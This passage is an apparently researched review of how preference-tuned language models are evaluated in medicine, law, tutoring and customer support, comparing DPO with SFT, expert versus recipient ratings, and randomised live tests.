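In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) provide some of the clearest evidence in favour of DPO. They trained two open models with SFT, chose the best version of each, and trained it further with DPO, using the answers from the SFT data as the preferred answers. One test had 410 questions from medical licensing exams, rewritten without the multiple-choice options. At least two physicians marked each answer against the official key, and they agreed with each other 97.2% of the time.

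| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 33% | 40% |

Both gains from DPO were statistically significant (p = 0.003 and 0.004), and neither a model judge nor a resemblance in style could have produced them. The team didn't continue SFT for as long as DPO, but they had trained the SFT models until the validation error levelled off, so further SFT would probably have added little. DPO did use extra information, because the rejected answers were wrong options from the original exam, but preference comparisons are meant to let a model learn from plausible mistakes.

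The benefit of DPO depended on the task. It also helped both models decide whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message, but it didn't help them apply a simple rule for recognising urinary tract infections, which SFT had already taught them almost perfectly. DPO raised the ratings of summaries slightly, from 4.21 to 4.34 out of 5 for Llama 3. The summary result is weaker evidence because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and gave the ratings.

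General-purpose models provide further examples. Geng and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from weaker models. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight standard benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised it to 64.5. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same pattern in mathematics and coding, though its evidence comes from a single run.

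Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that improving the preferred answers consistently improved results, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. The starting model may explain much of the disagreement. If the preferred answers are worse than what the model already writes, imitating them does harm, and only the contrast with the rejected answers can help. If the preferred answers are much better, imitation may capture most of the benefit. Applied teams usually take their preferred answers from professionals or stronger models, so they are more likely to be in the second situation, where the SFT control is hardest to beat.

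A preference-tuned model that beats the original SFT model may not beat one that receives further SFT. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to write formal reasoning that software can check. In one comparison, the DPO model beat the original SFT model on all four measures, but a model that received further SFT beat the DPO model on two of them.

### A real gain in the wrong score

An ablation can show that part of the training changed a score, but not that the score measures the right thing. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyzed answers to clinical cases and found that those that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with ratings of qualities critical to safety. A team could train on those preferences, run every control in the table above, and correctly conclude that the preferences had raised the win rate, even if the model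 had also become more dangerous.

The furniture shop could make the same mistake if its raters liked replies that promise a new door by Friday. A model trained on shuffled labels would not make these promises, and one trained with SFT on the preferred replies would make fewer of them, so the team could be confident that the raters' comparisons had taught the model to make them. The team would still have to ask the customers or check the delivery records to find out whether the doors arrived.

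## Whose judgment counts, and whether recipients are asked

Few of the papers discussed so far report asking the people who receive the outputs to judge them. For nine of them, the table below shows who or what supplied the preferred answers, who judged the tuned model, and whether those judges included any recipients. One row describes *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, in which Tsai and Chen trained a model to comfort worried patients.

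| Paper and task | Source of the preferred answer | Who or what judged the result | Intended recipient | Did recipients judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ge: replies to hotel reviews | Hotel managers | Similarity to managers' replies; three people who had stayed in hotels | The guest who wrote the review | No |
| Yoon and colleagues: small talk and bookings | Gemini's choices between two replies | Gemini; ten raters | The person making a booking | No |
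| Tsai and Chen: online medical questions | A model's softened version of the doctor's reply | Two models; similarity scores | The patient | No |
| Umucu and colleagues: dementia care | A model prompted to be kind and simple | A model judge | The caregiver | No |
| Liu and colleagues: infertility treatment | Doctors' recorded decisions | Match with the records; doctors, except for the DPO version | The couple in treatment | No |
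| Zhang and colleagues: medical questions | Medical postgraduates and doctors | GPT-4; doctors | The patient | No |
| Lu and colleagues: legal consultations | Answers that experts approved | Similarity scores; GPT-4o; unidentified raters | The person with the legal problem | Not reported |
| Hu and colleagues: legal questions | Answers that GPT-4-turbo helped to write | A citation check; GPT-4-turbo; three lawyers on samples | The person with the legal problem | No |
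| Scarlatos and colleagues: mathematics tutoring | The higher-scoring of two candidate remarks | The same scores; two university students | The school student | No |

These papers aren't a representative sample, so the last column doesn't show how rarely researchers ask recipients. The second column shows that researchers also disagree about whether a model should imitate professionals. Wang and Ge train their model to write like the professional who replied, while Tsai and Chen train theirs not to.

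### When the doctor's reply is the rejected answer

Tsai and Chen used real exchanges from HealthCareMagic, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. They found the doctors' replies too brief and lacking in emotional tone. In one exchange, a patient asked why an eardrum that had ruptured seven years earlier still hurt if it had healed. The doctor answered that an eardrum heals the way cut skin does, which doesn't explain the pain.

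GPT-4o mini rewrote both sides of about 50,000 exchanges. It changed the patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and the doctor's reply to soothe that emotion while keeping the original information. For DPO, the rewritten reply was the preferred answer and the doctor's original was the rejected one. The model being trained was a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

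The test used questions from another medical website, rewritten in the same way. EmoLLaMA, a model that specialises in emotion, scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring each answer was. To check that the model still conveyed medical knowledge, Tsai and Chen measured how many words its answers shared with the doctor's original and with the softened version:

| Version | Average emotion score | BLEU-1 against the doctor's original | BLEU-1 against the softened reply |
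|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.54 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| Untuned, with a prompt asking for emotional replies | 0.64 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| SFT on the softened replies | 0.64 | 27.3 | 44.5 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 | 37.7 |

DPO produced the highest emotion score, but a prompt alone produced 0.10 of the 0.13-point gain. DPO also scored lower than SFT on both measures of "knowledge". Tsai and Chen suggest that both answers in each pair already contained the medical information, so comparing them taught the model little about it. The main consistent difference between the answers was tone, and DPO tends to exaggerate whatever difference the pairs contain, as it did with section headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

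The study therefore trains the model to avoid the doctor's reply, then tests its medical knowledge against a similar reply. This would be consistent if training could reject a doctor's tone while keeping the facts, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected reply relative to the preferred one. BLEU can't show whether the model kept the facts, because it counts matching words.

One of the published examples suggests that they sometimes didn't. A patient whose condom had broken was terrified of having caught HIV, despite several negative tests over three months. The DPO model wrote that it was proud of the patient for seeking help, that the symptoms could be related to the exposure, and that it would prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk. Such preventive treatment has to start within 72 hours of exposure. The reply also left out the most reassuring fact available, that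 repeated negative tests over three months make infection very unlikely. The SFT model's answer was shorter and also wrong in places, telling the patient, for example, that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV".

A doctor would probably have rejected the DPO answer at once, but a frightened patient might have found it comforting. Tsai and Chen report no ratings from doctors or patients, though they acknowledge that DPO's emphasis on emotional support can make its answers less informative.

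Other researchers have softened doctors' language with more safeguards, or for different purposes. The editing prompt in *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) lets a model change the tone of a physician's reply but forbids new medical facts, new advice and false reassurance. It also tells the model to keep the reply roughly the same length. A rule against new advice would have excluded the HIV prescription. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), the prompt for rewriting doctors' transcripts describes the messages as "not as empathetic and well structured as I would like". The "I" is the person who wrote the prompt, so a researcher rather than a patient set the standard of empathy.

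*TD-DPO* (2026), which concerns conversations between doctors and autistic children, takes the opposite approach to Tsai and Chen. It treats the doctor's reply as correct and has a model make the smallest edits that turn it into a bad one. If a child says that apples are blue, the rejected version might have the doctor agree or call the child smart. This warmth is a mistake because the child is supposed to be learning the names of colours.

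Physicians' tone can also become the standard by default. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), 84% of physicians' answers in one comparison were neutral in tone, 16% were negative and none were positive. When Gemini rephrased answers, 18% were positive, which the paper accurately describes as a stylistic shift away from "physician affective norms". Patients may prefer this shift.

### Patients rate replies from doctors and models

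Research on AI-drafted messages to patients has relied largely on the judgment of the clinicians who send them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. Common measures were the length of the draft and its edit distance, which is how much a clinician changed before sending it. Edit distance reflects the clinician's behaviour, and a doctor may leave a draft unchanged because it is excellent or because they are short of time.

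In one study covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 health professionals rated ten replies from GPT-3.5 higher for empathy and readability than ten from doctors.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked patients instead. In late 2023, they surveyed a volunteer panel at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, and 1,455 of its 2,511 members responded. Almost all the members were current or former patients. They sent each respondent three invented exchanges: one about a prescription refill, one about a side effect and one about a scan that might show cancer.

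Physicians wrote one reply to each message and GPT-3.5 wrote another, which physicians checked for accuracy and changed only slightly. The researchers also labeled the replies at random, telling some respondents that a clinician had written the reply, others that AI had, and the rest nothing about its source. Because some labels were false, the researchers could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

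| Comparison, on a five-point scale of satisfaction | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text by GPT-3.5 rather than by a physician | +0.30 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Label naming a human author rather than AI | +0.13 | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| No label rather than a label naming AI | +0.09 | 0.01 to 0.17 |

Patients also rated feeling cared for 0.43 points higher when they read the model's text. The differences were modest in practice, since 85.0% were satisfied with the model's replies and 75.6% with the physicians'. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on whether the model or a physician wrote the reply. If the effects of author and label add, an honestly labelled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labelled physician's reply.

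The effect of the label is a more secure result than the comparison between AI and physician replies, because the same texts appeared under every label. A great many people rated the replies, but there were only six, one from the AI and one from a physician on each of three topics. The study therefore shows convincingly only that these patients preferred these three AI texts to these three physician texts. The AI texts tended to be longer and more detailed, and a physician with more time might have done as well.

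The respondents were patients, but here they were acting as raters, reading about someone else's prescription or scan. A person waiting to hear about a real tumour might care less about tone and more about getting an appointment. The panel was also well educated; about 80% of the respondents whose education was known had a college degree.

People were slightly less satisfied with the same message when they thought AI had written it, so a hospital could raise satisfaction by hiding its use of AI. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would worsen an existing imbalance of power. On their view, patients' ratings are good evidence of how a message feels but can't be used to decide what patients are owed.

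### Advice that people feel confident acting on

In law, a reader's confidence can be harmful if the advice is wrong. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave members of the British public 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property, which three lawyers and GPT-4o had each answered. Each participant saw nine answers from the lawyers and nine from GPT-4o, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

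| Experiment | Participants | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were more confident in the model's advice than in the lawyers', and a second experiment found the same. Among people who did know, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They rated both kinds of advice higher on average than the first group did, especially the lawyers', but the statistical evidence that the gap between the two kinds changed is weak. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart and did only a little better than chance. Given one answer from each source, they would have ranked them correctly 59% of the time.

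Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess whether the advice was correct. In one of their published examples, a person asked about a ticket their father had received for breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model treated this as the name of a real statute and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer guessed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns orders for particular roads, and explained that the father may have broken a restriction on waiting there. The model's answer is smoother and more certain, and readers without legal training can't easily see that it builds on a mistake the lawyer corrected.

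A higher score for willingness to act on advice is a worse result if the advice is wrong. Using such ratings as preference labels could train a model to sound confident. The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to 170, but harder to read by a standard formula based on word and sentence length, so the ratings didn't simply reward plain language. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

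### What students' ratings track

Students who rate help with their own work are recipients in the full sense. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a large introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's code failed a test, an AI tutor gave written feedback, which the student could rate from "misleading or wrong" to "helpful, all fixed". The study compared 3,869 ratings with GPT-4.1's scores for the teaching quality of the feedback and its judgments of whether the student's next version of the code used the feedback correctly. The study's two tutors were both GPT-4 with different prompts, so the results are about how to evaluate tutors, not about preference tuning.

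Students were more likely to call feedback helpful if they had used it and if it guided them towards the next step. With the other measures held constant, feedback that clearly identified a mistake was slightly less likely to please them, even though this is one of the rubric's desired qualities.

Niousha and colleagues conclude that students' behaviour is more strongly associated with their ratings than teaching quality is. But in their models, each explained almost none of the variation in ratings. Pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that explains nothing, was 0.0047 for behaviour and 0.0048 for teaching quality. Asking students for ratings is therefore no substitute for measuring behaviour or teaching quality, or vice versa.

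Successful edits can also be misleading. When the older tutor revealed the answer, students correctly applied 67.8% of the feedback they used, compared with 50.9% when it didn't, probably because they copied the answer. Students also rated feedback slightly higher when it revealed the answer, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so the study gives little support to the suspicion that students reward a tutor for doing their work. The team didn't measure what students learned.

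Ratings of a tool may also reflect how a student feels about the whole course. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students who thought the AI aids had improved their experience outnumbered those who thought the aids had worsened it by 16 to 1. The first group gave the statement "I learned a lot in this course" an average rating of 4.18, compared with 3.35 from the second group. The aids may have caused the difference, or students who enjoyed the course may have rated everything in it generously.

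Students' comments can reveal goals that a teaching rubric omits. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), most cybersecurity students who compared an AI tutor with human teaching assistants rated the tutor lower, including 61.1% on clearing up confusion and 58.1% on understanding concepts. When asked what the tutor did better, students most often mentioned its constant availability, and some valued not feeling judged. An expert reading transcripts would notice the weaker explanations but might not think to score whether students felt comfortable asking basic questions at any hour.

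In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025), both teachers and learners were willing to use the tutor, but the teachers' ratings were more consistently positive, so teachers' ratings alone don't show how learners judge it.

### Asking people what a good answer is

In all these studies, researchers decided what to ask about, but recipients can also help choose the criteria. Hagan (2024), in *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, argues that community members' views should counterbalance what lawyers, court officials and regulators propose on the public's behalf.

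*Measuring What Matters: A Quality Rubric for Legal AI Answers* summarises later work by Hagan's team. In that work, 46 community members tried AI tools for legal help and commented on how useful and trustworthy the tools were. The team also had 21 legal professionals rank possible criteria by importance, and legal experts looked for mistakes in real AI answers.

The consultation produced some criteria that a test of legal accuracy would miss. People wanted to know what to do next, so "Your landlord is violating tenant laws" is a poor answer even if it is true. A better one gives the deadline for replying, the right form and the address of a local legal aid service. Both groups ranked statute citations fairly low because most people don't read them. A citation can still help a tenant check an answer or persuade a landlord. Statutes make up a quarter of the content score in *LexReward*, and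 Hu and colleagues built their training around citing them correctly. Checking citations is a good way to catch invented law, but a client may not notice the improvement.

Professional knowledge was just as important for other criteria. In many US states, a tenant can legally withhold rent if the landlord fails to make repairs, but a tenant who does so may face an eviction case and lose it over a missed step. An answer that states only the right is accurate but dangerous because it leaves out this risk. Someone who has never seen such a case can't be expected to ask for a warning about it.

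Experts and recipients can also want opposite things. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* notes that lawyers and regulators routinely call for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a lawyer before acting. But Hagan's study found that too many warnings can discourage people from acting, and most people who look for legal help online have no lawyer to consult. For a tenant with seven days to answer an eviction notice, doing nothing may be the worst choice. A warning that names a specific risk and a free service would meet both concerns better than a general disclaimer.

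Consultation can also uncover objections to using AI at all. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) lists among the public's concerns the absence of a human element, growing dependence on AI, and the view that people should settle legal conflicts by talking to each other. Someone with that last view can't express it by choosing between two chatbot replies.

A project can put lay people's needs first and still have experts decide what counts as a good answer. *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions* (2024) collected 323 real questions from lay people and had law students write the answers, which legal experts vetted. This makes the questions realistic and the answers more legally reliable, but it doesn't test whether the people who asked would understand those answers.

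### Experts, recipients and operators

The case for experts is strongest when an answer can be wrong without the reader noticing, as with the HIV prescription and the imaginary traffic statute. Customers, patients and clients consult professionals because they lack the knowledge to judge the answer themselves, so their approval can't show that it's correct.

But experts can misjudge some aspects of an answer. A doctor, for example, can misjudge what patients will understand. Experts also don't always share one standard. In the infertility study, the doctors on the panel chose the original physicians' decisions least often, and Lu and colleagues judged most of the reference answers in a standard legal test to be wrong. Experts' judgments also reflect their profession's priorities, which may explain some of the demand for disclaimers.

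Recipients have a better claim to judge clarity, respect and whether an answer serves their own goals. Only the customer with the cracked wardrobe door knows whether a refund or a new door would be more useful. If a patient finds a message cold, it makes little sense for a panel of doctors to overrule them. But recipients can be wrong about clarity too, because they may think they have understood something when they haven't. Researchers can check by asking them to explain the advice or say what they would do next, then having an expert compare their response with what the advice meant.

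Recipients' preferences are harder to rely on when a reply is flattering. A customer told that a complaint is completely justified, or a student told that a muddled essay is excellent, may sincerely prefer that reply, even though the preference may conflict with their reason for asking for help. Asking the student again after the essay has been graded would give a better-informed judgment.

Operators know the rules, pay for mistakes and can see thousands of cases, so they can tell whether a promised refund is allowed. Testing whether an assistant follows their rules is legitimate if the test is described that way. *Beyond IVR* (2026), for example, uses a simulated customer to test how well support assistants follow a business's procedures. A high score means the assistant followed those procedures, which is good for the customer only if the procedures themselves are good for the customer.

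Operators' replies are also a less reliable standard than they look. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, checked 2,760 replies that operators had sent to customers about a company's referral programme. They divided the replies into 8,680 factual claims and found that the documents and customer records available to their AI agent fully supported 74.8% of them. The rest weren't necessarily false, since about half concerned missing or incomplete customer records, and the operator may have known something the agent couldn't look up. A model that imitates such replies learns to state facts it can't check, as Wang and Ge's model did when it claimed to have spoken to the hotel's management.

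Stoianov and colleagues therefore rewarded their agent for covering only the operators' verified claims and for making statements that the evidence supported. They also trained a second version with an added reward for matching the company's templates for good answers. A model judge calibrated against human annotations preferred the second version in 74.2% of comparisons that weren't ties. But the company wanted conversations closed without a human operator, and with real customers the second version did this 78.6% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the version without the template reward.

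That result is an operator's measure. The team notes that a closed conversation isn't necessarily a solved problem, and it tracked whether customers made contact again. A furniture shop that counted only closed complaints would count a reply as a success even if it made the customer give up.

### Disagreement as information

When people disagree about an answer, teams usually average their ratings or take a majority vote. This is reasonable if there is a right answer and some raters missed it, but it loses information if people want different things.

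Suppose the shop asks customers to choose between a warm reply with a long apology and a brief one that gives only the new delivery date. The warm reply is preferred by 70% of people complaining for the first time but only 20% of those complaining for the third time. If four in five complaints are first complaints and the rest are third complaints, the warm reply's win rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

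A shop that looks only at the average will send everyone the warm reply, which 60% of customers prefer. If it sends the brief reply to people complaining for the third time, the share of customers who get the reply they prefer rises to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 72%. The average also doesn't show that when everyone gets the warm reply, four out of five of the customers the shop has already let down twice get the reply they like less.

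Keeping every customer's label in the training data doesn't solve this problem, because DPO can turn a small majority into near-unanimity. If 60% of the labels for a pair favour the warm reply, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest when

$$\sigma(\beta \times \text{gap}) = 0.6, \quad\text{so}\quad \text{gap} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}$$

where the gap is the difference between the two log ratios in the loss. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gap is about 4.05. This means that training multiplies the odds of the warm reply over the brief one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that was equally likely to write either reply before training would then choose the warm one 98% of the time. If the team replaces the labels with the majority's verdict, the pull is stronger still, because the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. To make use of the disagreement, the shop has to tell the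 model what divides its customers, for example by including the number of earlier complaints in the prompt.

The opposite mistake is to treat every disagreement as a difference in taste. If two raters disagree about whether the door will arrive on Friday, one of them is wrong, and the shop should check its records. If two lawyers disagree about a filing deadline, the client needs the correct date. Showing raters the relevant evidence and each other's reasons, then asking again, can help separate errors from differences in taste. If the disagreement disappears, it was probably a mistake or a misunderstanding, but if it remains, it may come from different values or from a question that experts haven't settled.

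### Which judge for which claim

Whoever or whatever supplied the preference labels is the right judge of whether a model's output fits those preferences. Tsai and Chen trained their model to be more soothing, and their emotion scores are reasonable evidence that it became so, but it would be a mistake to describe this result as patients' approval.

A claim that experts judge the output better needs people who do the relevant work, and the wording should say which qualities they judged.

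A claim that recipients judge the output better needs ratings from people with a real stake in the answer. The Berkeley students had one because they were trying to fix their own code. The Duke patients and the British participants were imagining someone else's problem, though they still came much closer to having a stake than a model judge does. Experts still have to check the facts before the ratings count in a system's favour, as physicians did with the replies the Duke patients read.

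Whether recipients fare better depends on what happens to them, so nobody's opinion can establish it. But someone still has to judge what to count. A shop might count closed complaints, a lawyer correctly filed forms, and a tenant only whether the family kept its home.

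## Live tests and randomised trials

In a live test, people use a system for their own purposes and researchers record what happens. If the furniture shop let its staff decide which complaints to send to the tuned model, they would probably choose the easy ones, and the model would look good even if it were no better than the old one. With random assignment, a computer chooses at random which model each customer gets. On average, the two groups then have equally difficult complaints and equally patient customers, so any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the difference between the models. Companies call this an A/B test, and medical researchers call it a randomised controlled trial.

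If the shop assigned 2,000 customers to each model, the SFT model might solve 60% of problems within a week and the tuned model 64%. The 4-percentage-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 1 to 7 points. This result would support the fourth-level claim that recipients fare better.

A shop that tests a preference-tuned chatbot on its customers can credit the tuning with an improvement only if nothing else differed between the groups. If one group used an old scripted chatbot and the other used the tuned model with access to delivery records, the records might explain the whole improvement. Most published trials compare complete products in this way, so they can't show what preference tuning contributed. The live tests that come closest to isolating its effect are mainly in customer service.

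### Support work done without staff

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitates what support staff do on screen, such as opening a procedure, filling in a form or messaging a customer. A seven-billion-parameter model predicts the next action. At first, staff approved or corrected every action that could affect a customer. The team then trained a second model, the critic, on those decisions. The system now takes such actions by itself only if the critic scores them highly enough. Otherwise, it hands over to a person.

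Three A/B tests assigned customers at random and measured how long staff spent on each customer:

| Comparison | Customers per group | Staff time per customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, then the system | 15,500 | 227 s → 139 s | −39% |
| Scripted chatbot with staff, then the system | 77,000 | 125 s → 105 s | −16% |
| System with a person confirming the final step, then without | 17,000 | 188 s → 150 s | −20% |

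Borovkov and colleagues report a 25% time saving in the last test, but that is a percentage of the new time. Measured against the old time, as in their other two tests, the saving is 20%.

Trained assessors from the company's quality department also scored random samples of chats from 0 to 100 for how correctly the problem was handled. They found no significant difference in any test. The samples were large (400 chats a day for each group of cases), so a big drop in quality is unlikely. But the assessors judged chats against the company's standards, and the tests' main outcomes don't include customers' opinions.

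The system completed 45% of sessions without staff. If a customer doesn't reply before a time limit, the session counts as automated, and any later message starts a new one. So the 45% may include sessions where the customer gave up. Measuring staff time per customer partly guards against this, because it includes the time staff spend with a customer who comes back and reaches a person.

None of these savings came from preference tuning. The team tried it offline, pairing each suggestion that staff had rejected with the action they took instead. The SFT model chose the recorded action 76.03% of the time, compared with 69.97% for DPO and 68.73% for a related method, anchored preference optimization.

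Borovkov and colleagues suggest several reasons. The pairs came only from moments when staff had intervened, which are harder than ordinary work. Many pairs also contained the same kind of correction, such as clicking a button instead of sending a message, so the model could learn to favour the button everywhere. The team also estimated that 37.2% of the rejected suggestions were acceptable, as staff might have added a polite phrase, for example, or made an optional check first.

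Part of the drop may be harmless, because this measure counts acceptable alternatives as errors. But the same feedback was more useful as SFT data and for training the critic, which learned from the rejections and determines when the system should stop. When the team added 40,000 of the corrected actions to the SFT data, accuracy on cases that staff had rejected rose from 14.88% to 25.72%, while accuracy on ordinary cases hardly changed.

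Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience at the delivery company Meituan. In *CARE*, they collected their support model's mistakes, cut each conversation off at the first wrong decision and wrote a corrected decision in its place. When they used these corrections for preference optimization, the model learned to hand customers to a person immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Supervised fine-tuning on the same corrections also failed, so the problem may be due more to the small amount of data than to the preference comparisons.

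The team adopted self-distillation, which kept the pass rate at 94.1%. In this method, the model makes its own decision, and a copy that has seen the diagnosis and the correction guides it towards a better one. In online comparisons with GPT-5.4, which had been doing the same job, customer satisfaction with the new model was 4.6 percentage points lower at first and 1.7 points higher after five rounds of training. Because the comparison was always with GPT-5.4, the trend is some evidence that the training helped customers. It isn't evidence for preference tuning, because the team rejected that method before any customer could try it.

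### Three trained versions meet the same customers

Stoianov and colleagues tested three trained versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B live. Over nine days, they randomly assigned 19,118 customers with questions about a referral programme to one of five systems, including these three. One version was trained by SFT on GPT-5.5's handling of real conversations. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate and complete answers, and one of these two was also rewarded for following the company's answer templates.

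| System | Conversations closed without staff | Change in staff time per customer | Reviewed conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scripted bot | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| SFT | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with template reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without template reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The clearest advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT was in safety. Assessors reviewed 800 conversations for each trained version and found about 25 critical errors for SFT and about 7 for the better reinforcement-learning version. The share of conversations closed differed by only about 2 percentage points, so a company that looked only at closures might have considered the two equally good and missed most of the benefit.

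This trial comes close to testing the training method, because the systems shared an underlying model, tools and documents. But the reward came from checking claims against evidence, not from preferences between two answers. The SFT and reinforcement-learning versions also learned from different sets of conversations, and the trial didn't include the untuned model. Including a version trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning would have shown what the second stage added, but the team tested that version only offline.

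The team then ran a larger A/B test of the winning version against the old bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The new system closed 80.8% of conversations without staff, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. Assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the new system's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. Fewer of the new system's customers made contact again within 48 hours (28.9% compared with 34.1%), although the gap had narrowed by the fifth day (39.8% compared with 42.7%).

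Customers' own ratings didn't improve. The average satisfaction score was 4.38 with the new system and 4.45 with the old one, and 20.4% of ratings were negative, compared with 18.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, only 8.8% of customers in the new group and 10.1% in the old group gave a rating. With so few responses, the margin of error for the difference in negative ratings is about 2.7 percentage points, so the new system's effect could have been anywhere from a 1-point reduction to a 4-point increase.

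Random assignment also can't guarantee that the people who answer a survey are comparable across groups. If the new system made some annoyed customers leave without rating it, the survey would understate dissatisfaction with the system.

### When support staff supply the preferences

In Airbnb's Agent-in-the-Loop pilot, Zhao and colleagues had 40 support staff compare drafted replies while handling more than 5,000 real cases. The staff also recorded whether they used a draft, which documents were relevant and what information was missing. The team trained the reply-writing model on the preferences with ORPO, which adds a preference penalty to the supervised fine-tuning loss, and used the other feedback to improve document search.

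| System | Helpfulness | Match with the sources staff cited | Response correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | 0.658 | 0.097 | 0.851 |
| Retrained on annotations made offline | 0.691 | 0.112 | 0.868 |
| Retrained on annotations made during live work | 0.713 | 0.134 | 0.882 |

Helpfulness reportedly rose 8.4%, from 0.658 to 0.713. The scores come from two models, one that the team trained on earlier staff preferences and GPT-4 with instructions based on the company's criteria. The gain is therefore mainly evidence that the output fits the training preferences, which is a first-level claim. The gain also can't be read as the effect of preference tuning, because the system had already received SFT and ORPO before the pilot, and improved search contributed to the later scores.

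The staff's behaviour is stronger evidence. They preferred the new system's replies in 60.12% of comparisons and the old system's in 33.32%, and they adopted 4.5% more of the suggestions. This supports the second-level claim that experts judge the output to be better. The paper doesn't describe assigning customers at random or asking them about the replies.

The pilot also shows that a preferred reply isn't always one that staff would send. Training on the stronger preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the match with cited sources from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only the preferred replies staff had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the match with sources improved to 0.137. Staff who have to send a reply to a customer may check it more carefully than someone choosing between two drafts.

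A separate Airbnb experiment did use random assignment, although it didn't involve preference tuning. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Friendly Knowledge Representation for Customer Support*, assigned staff and cases to groups that received different models' suggestions about what to do next, with more than 5,000 cases in each group:

| Source of suggestions | Offline accuracy | Average response time | Change in staff handling time |
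|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, reasoning step by step | 92% | 46.4 s | +3% |
| Large model, answering directly | 70% | 16.6 s | −3% |
| Small model after SFT, reasoning step by step | 85% | 4.5 s | −13% |

The most accurate model made staff slower than they were with no suggestions, because they had to wait for it. An offline comparison of accuracy would have led to the wrong choice of system. The same could happen with a preference-tuned model that writes better but longer replies.

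### Customer satisfaction at a bank

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests of five support assistants at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. After a conversation, customers rated how likely they were to recommend the service, and these ratings were a main outcome. A net promoter score is usually calculated from such ratings by subtracting the percentage of unfavourable ones from the percentage of highly favourable ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The bank also measured self-service, the share of requests resolved without staff.

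| Assistant | Change in promoter score | Change in self-service (percentage points) | Promoter score compared with expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

These large gains are in real customers' opinions, so they are much better evidence for a third-level claim than a model judge's scores. But the bank achieved them by changing prompts, tools and underlying models, without any fine-tuning. The first card-delivery assistant could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff, while the final one could track a card and order a replacement. Customers may have been happier simply because the final assistant could do something about their problem.

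The bank measures satisfaction with the assistant separately from satisfaction with staff, so the assistant's rate can rise simply because it transfers difficult customers. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant handles 50 easy complaints and 50 hard ones, and satisfies 40 of the customers with easy complaints and 20 of those with hard ones. Its satisfaction rate is 60%. If it transfers all the hard complaints to staff, the rate rises to 80%, although it serves nobody better. Gupta and colleagues point out this trade-off, so they report self-service alongside satisfaction. Both measures rose for four of the five assistants, so transferring difficult customers can't by itself explain most of the gains.

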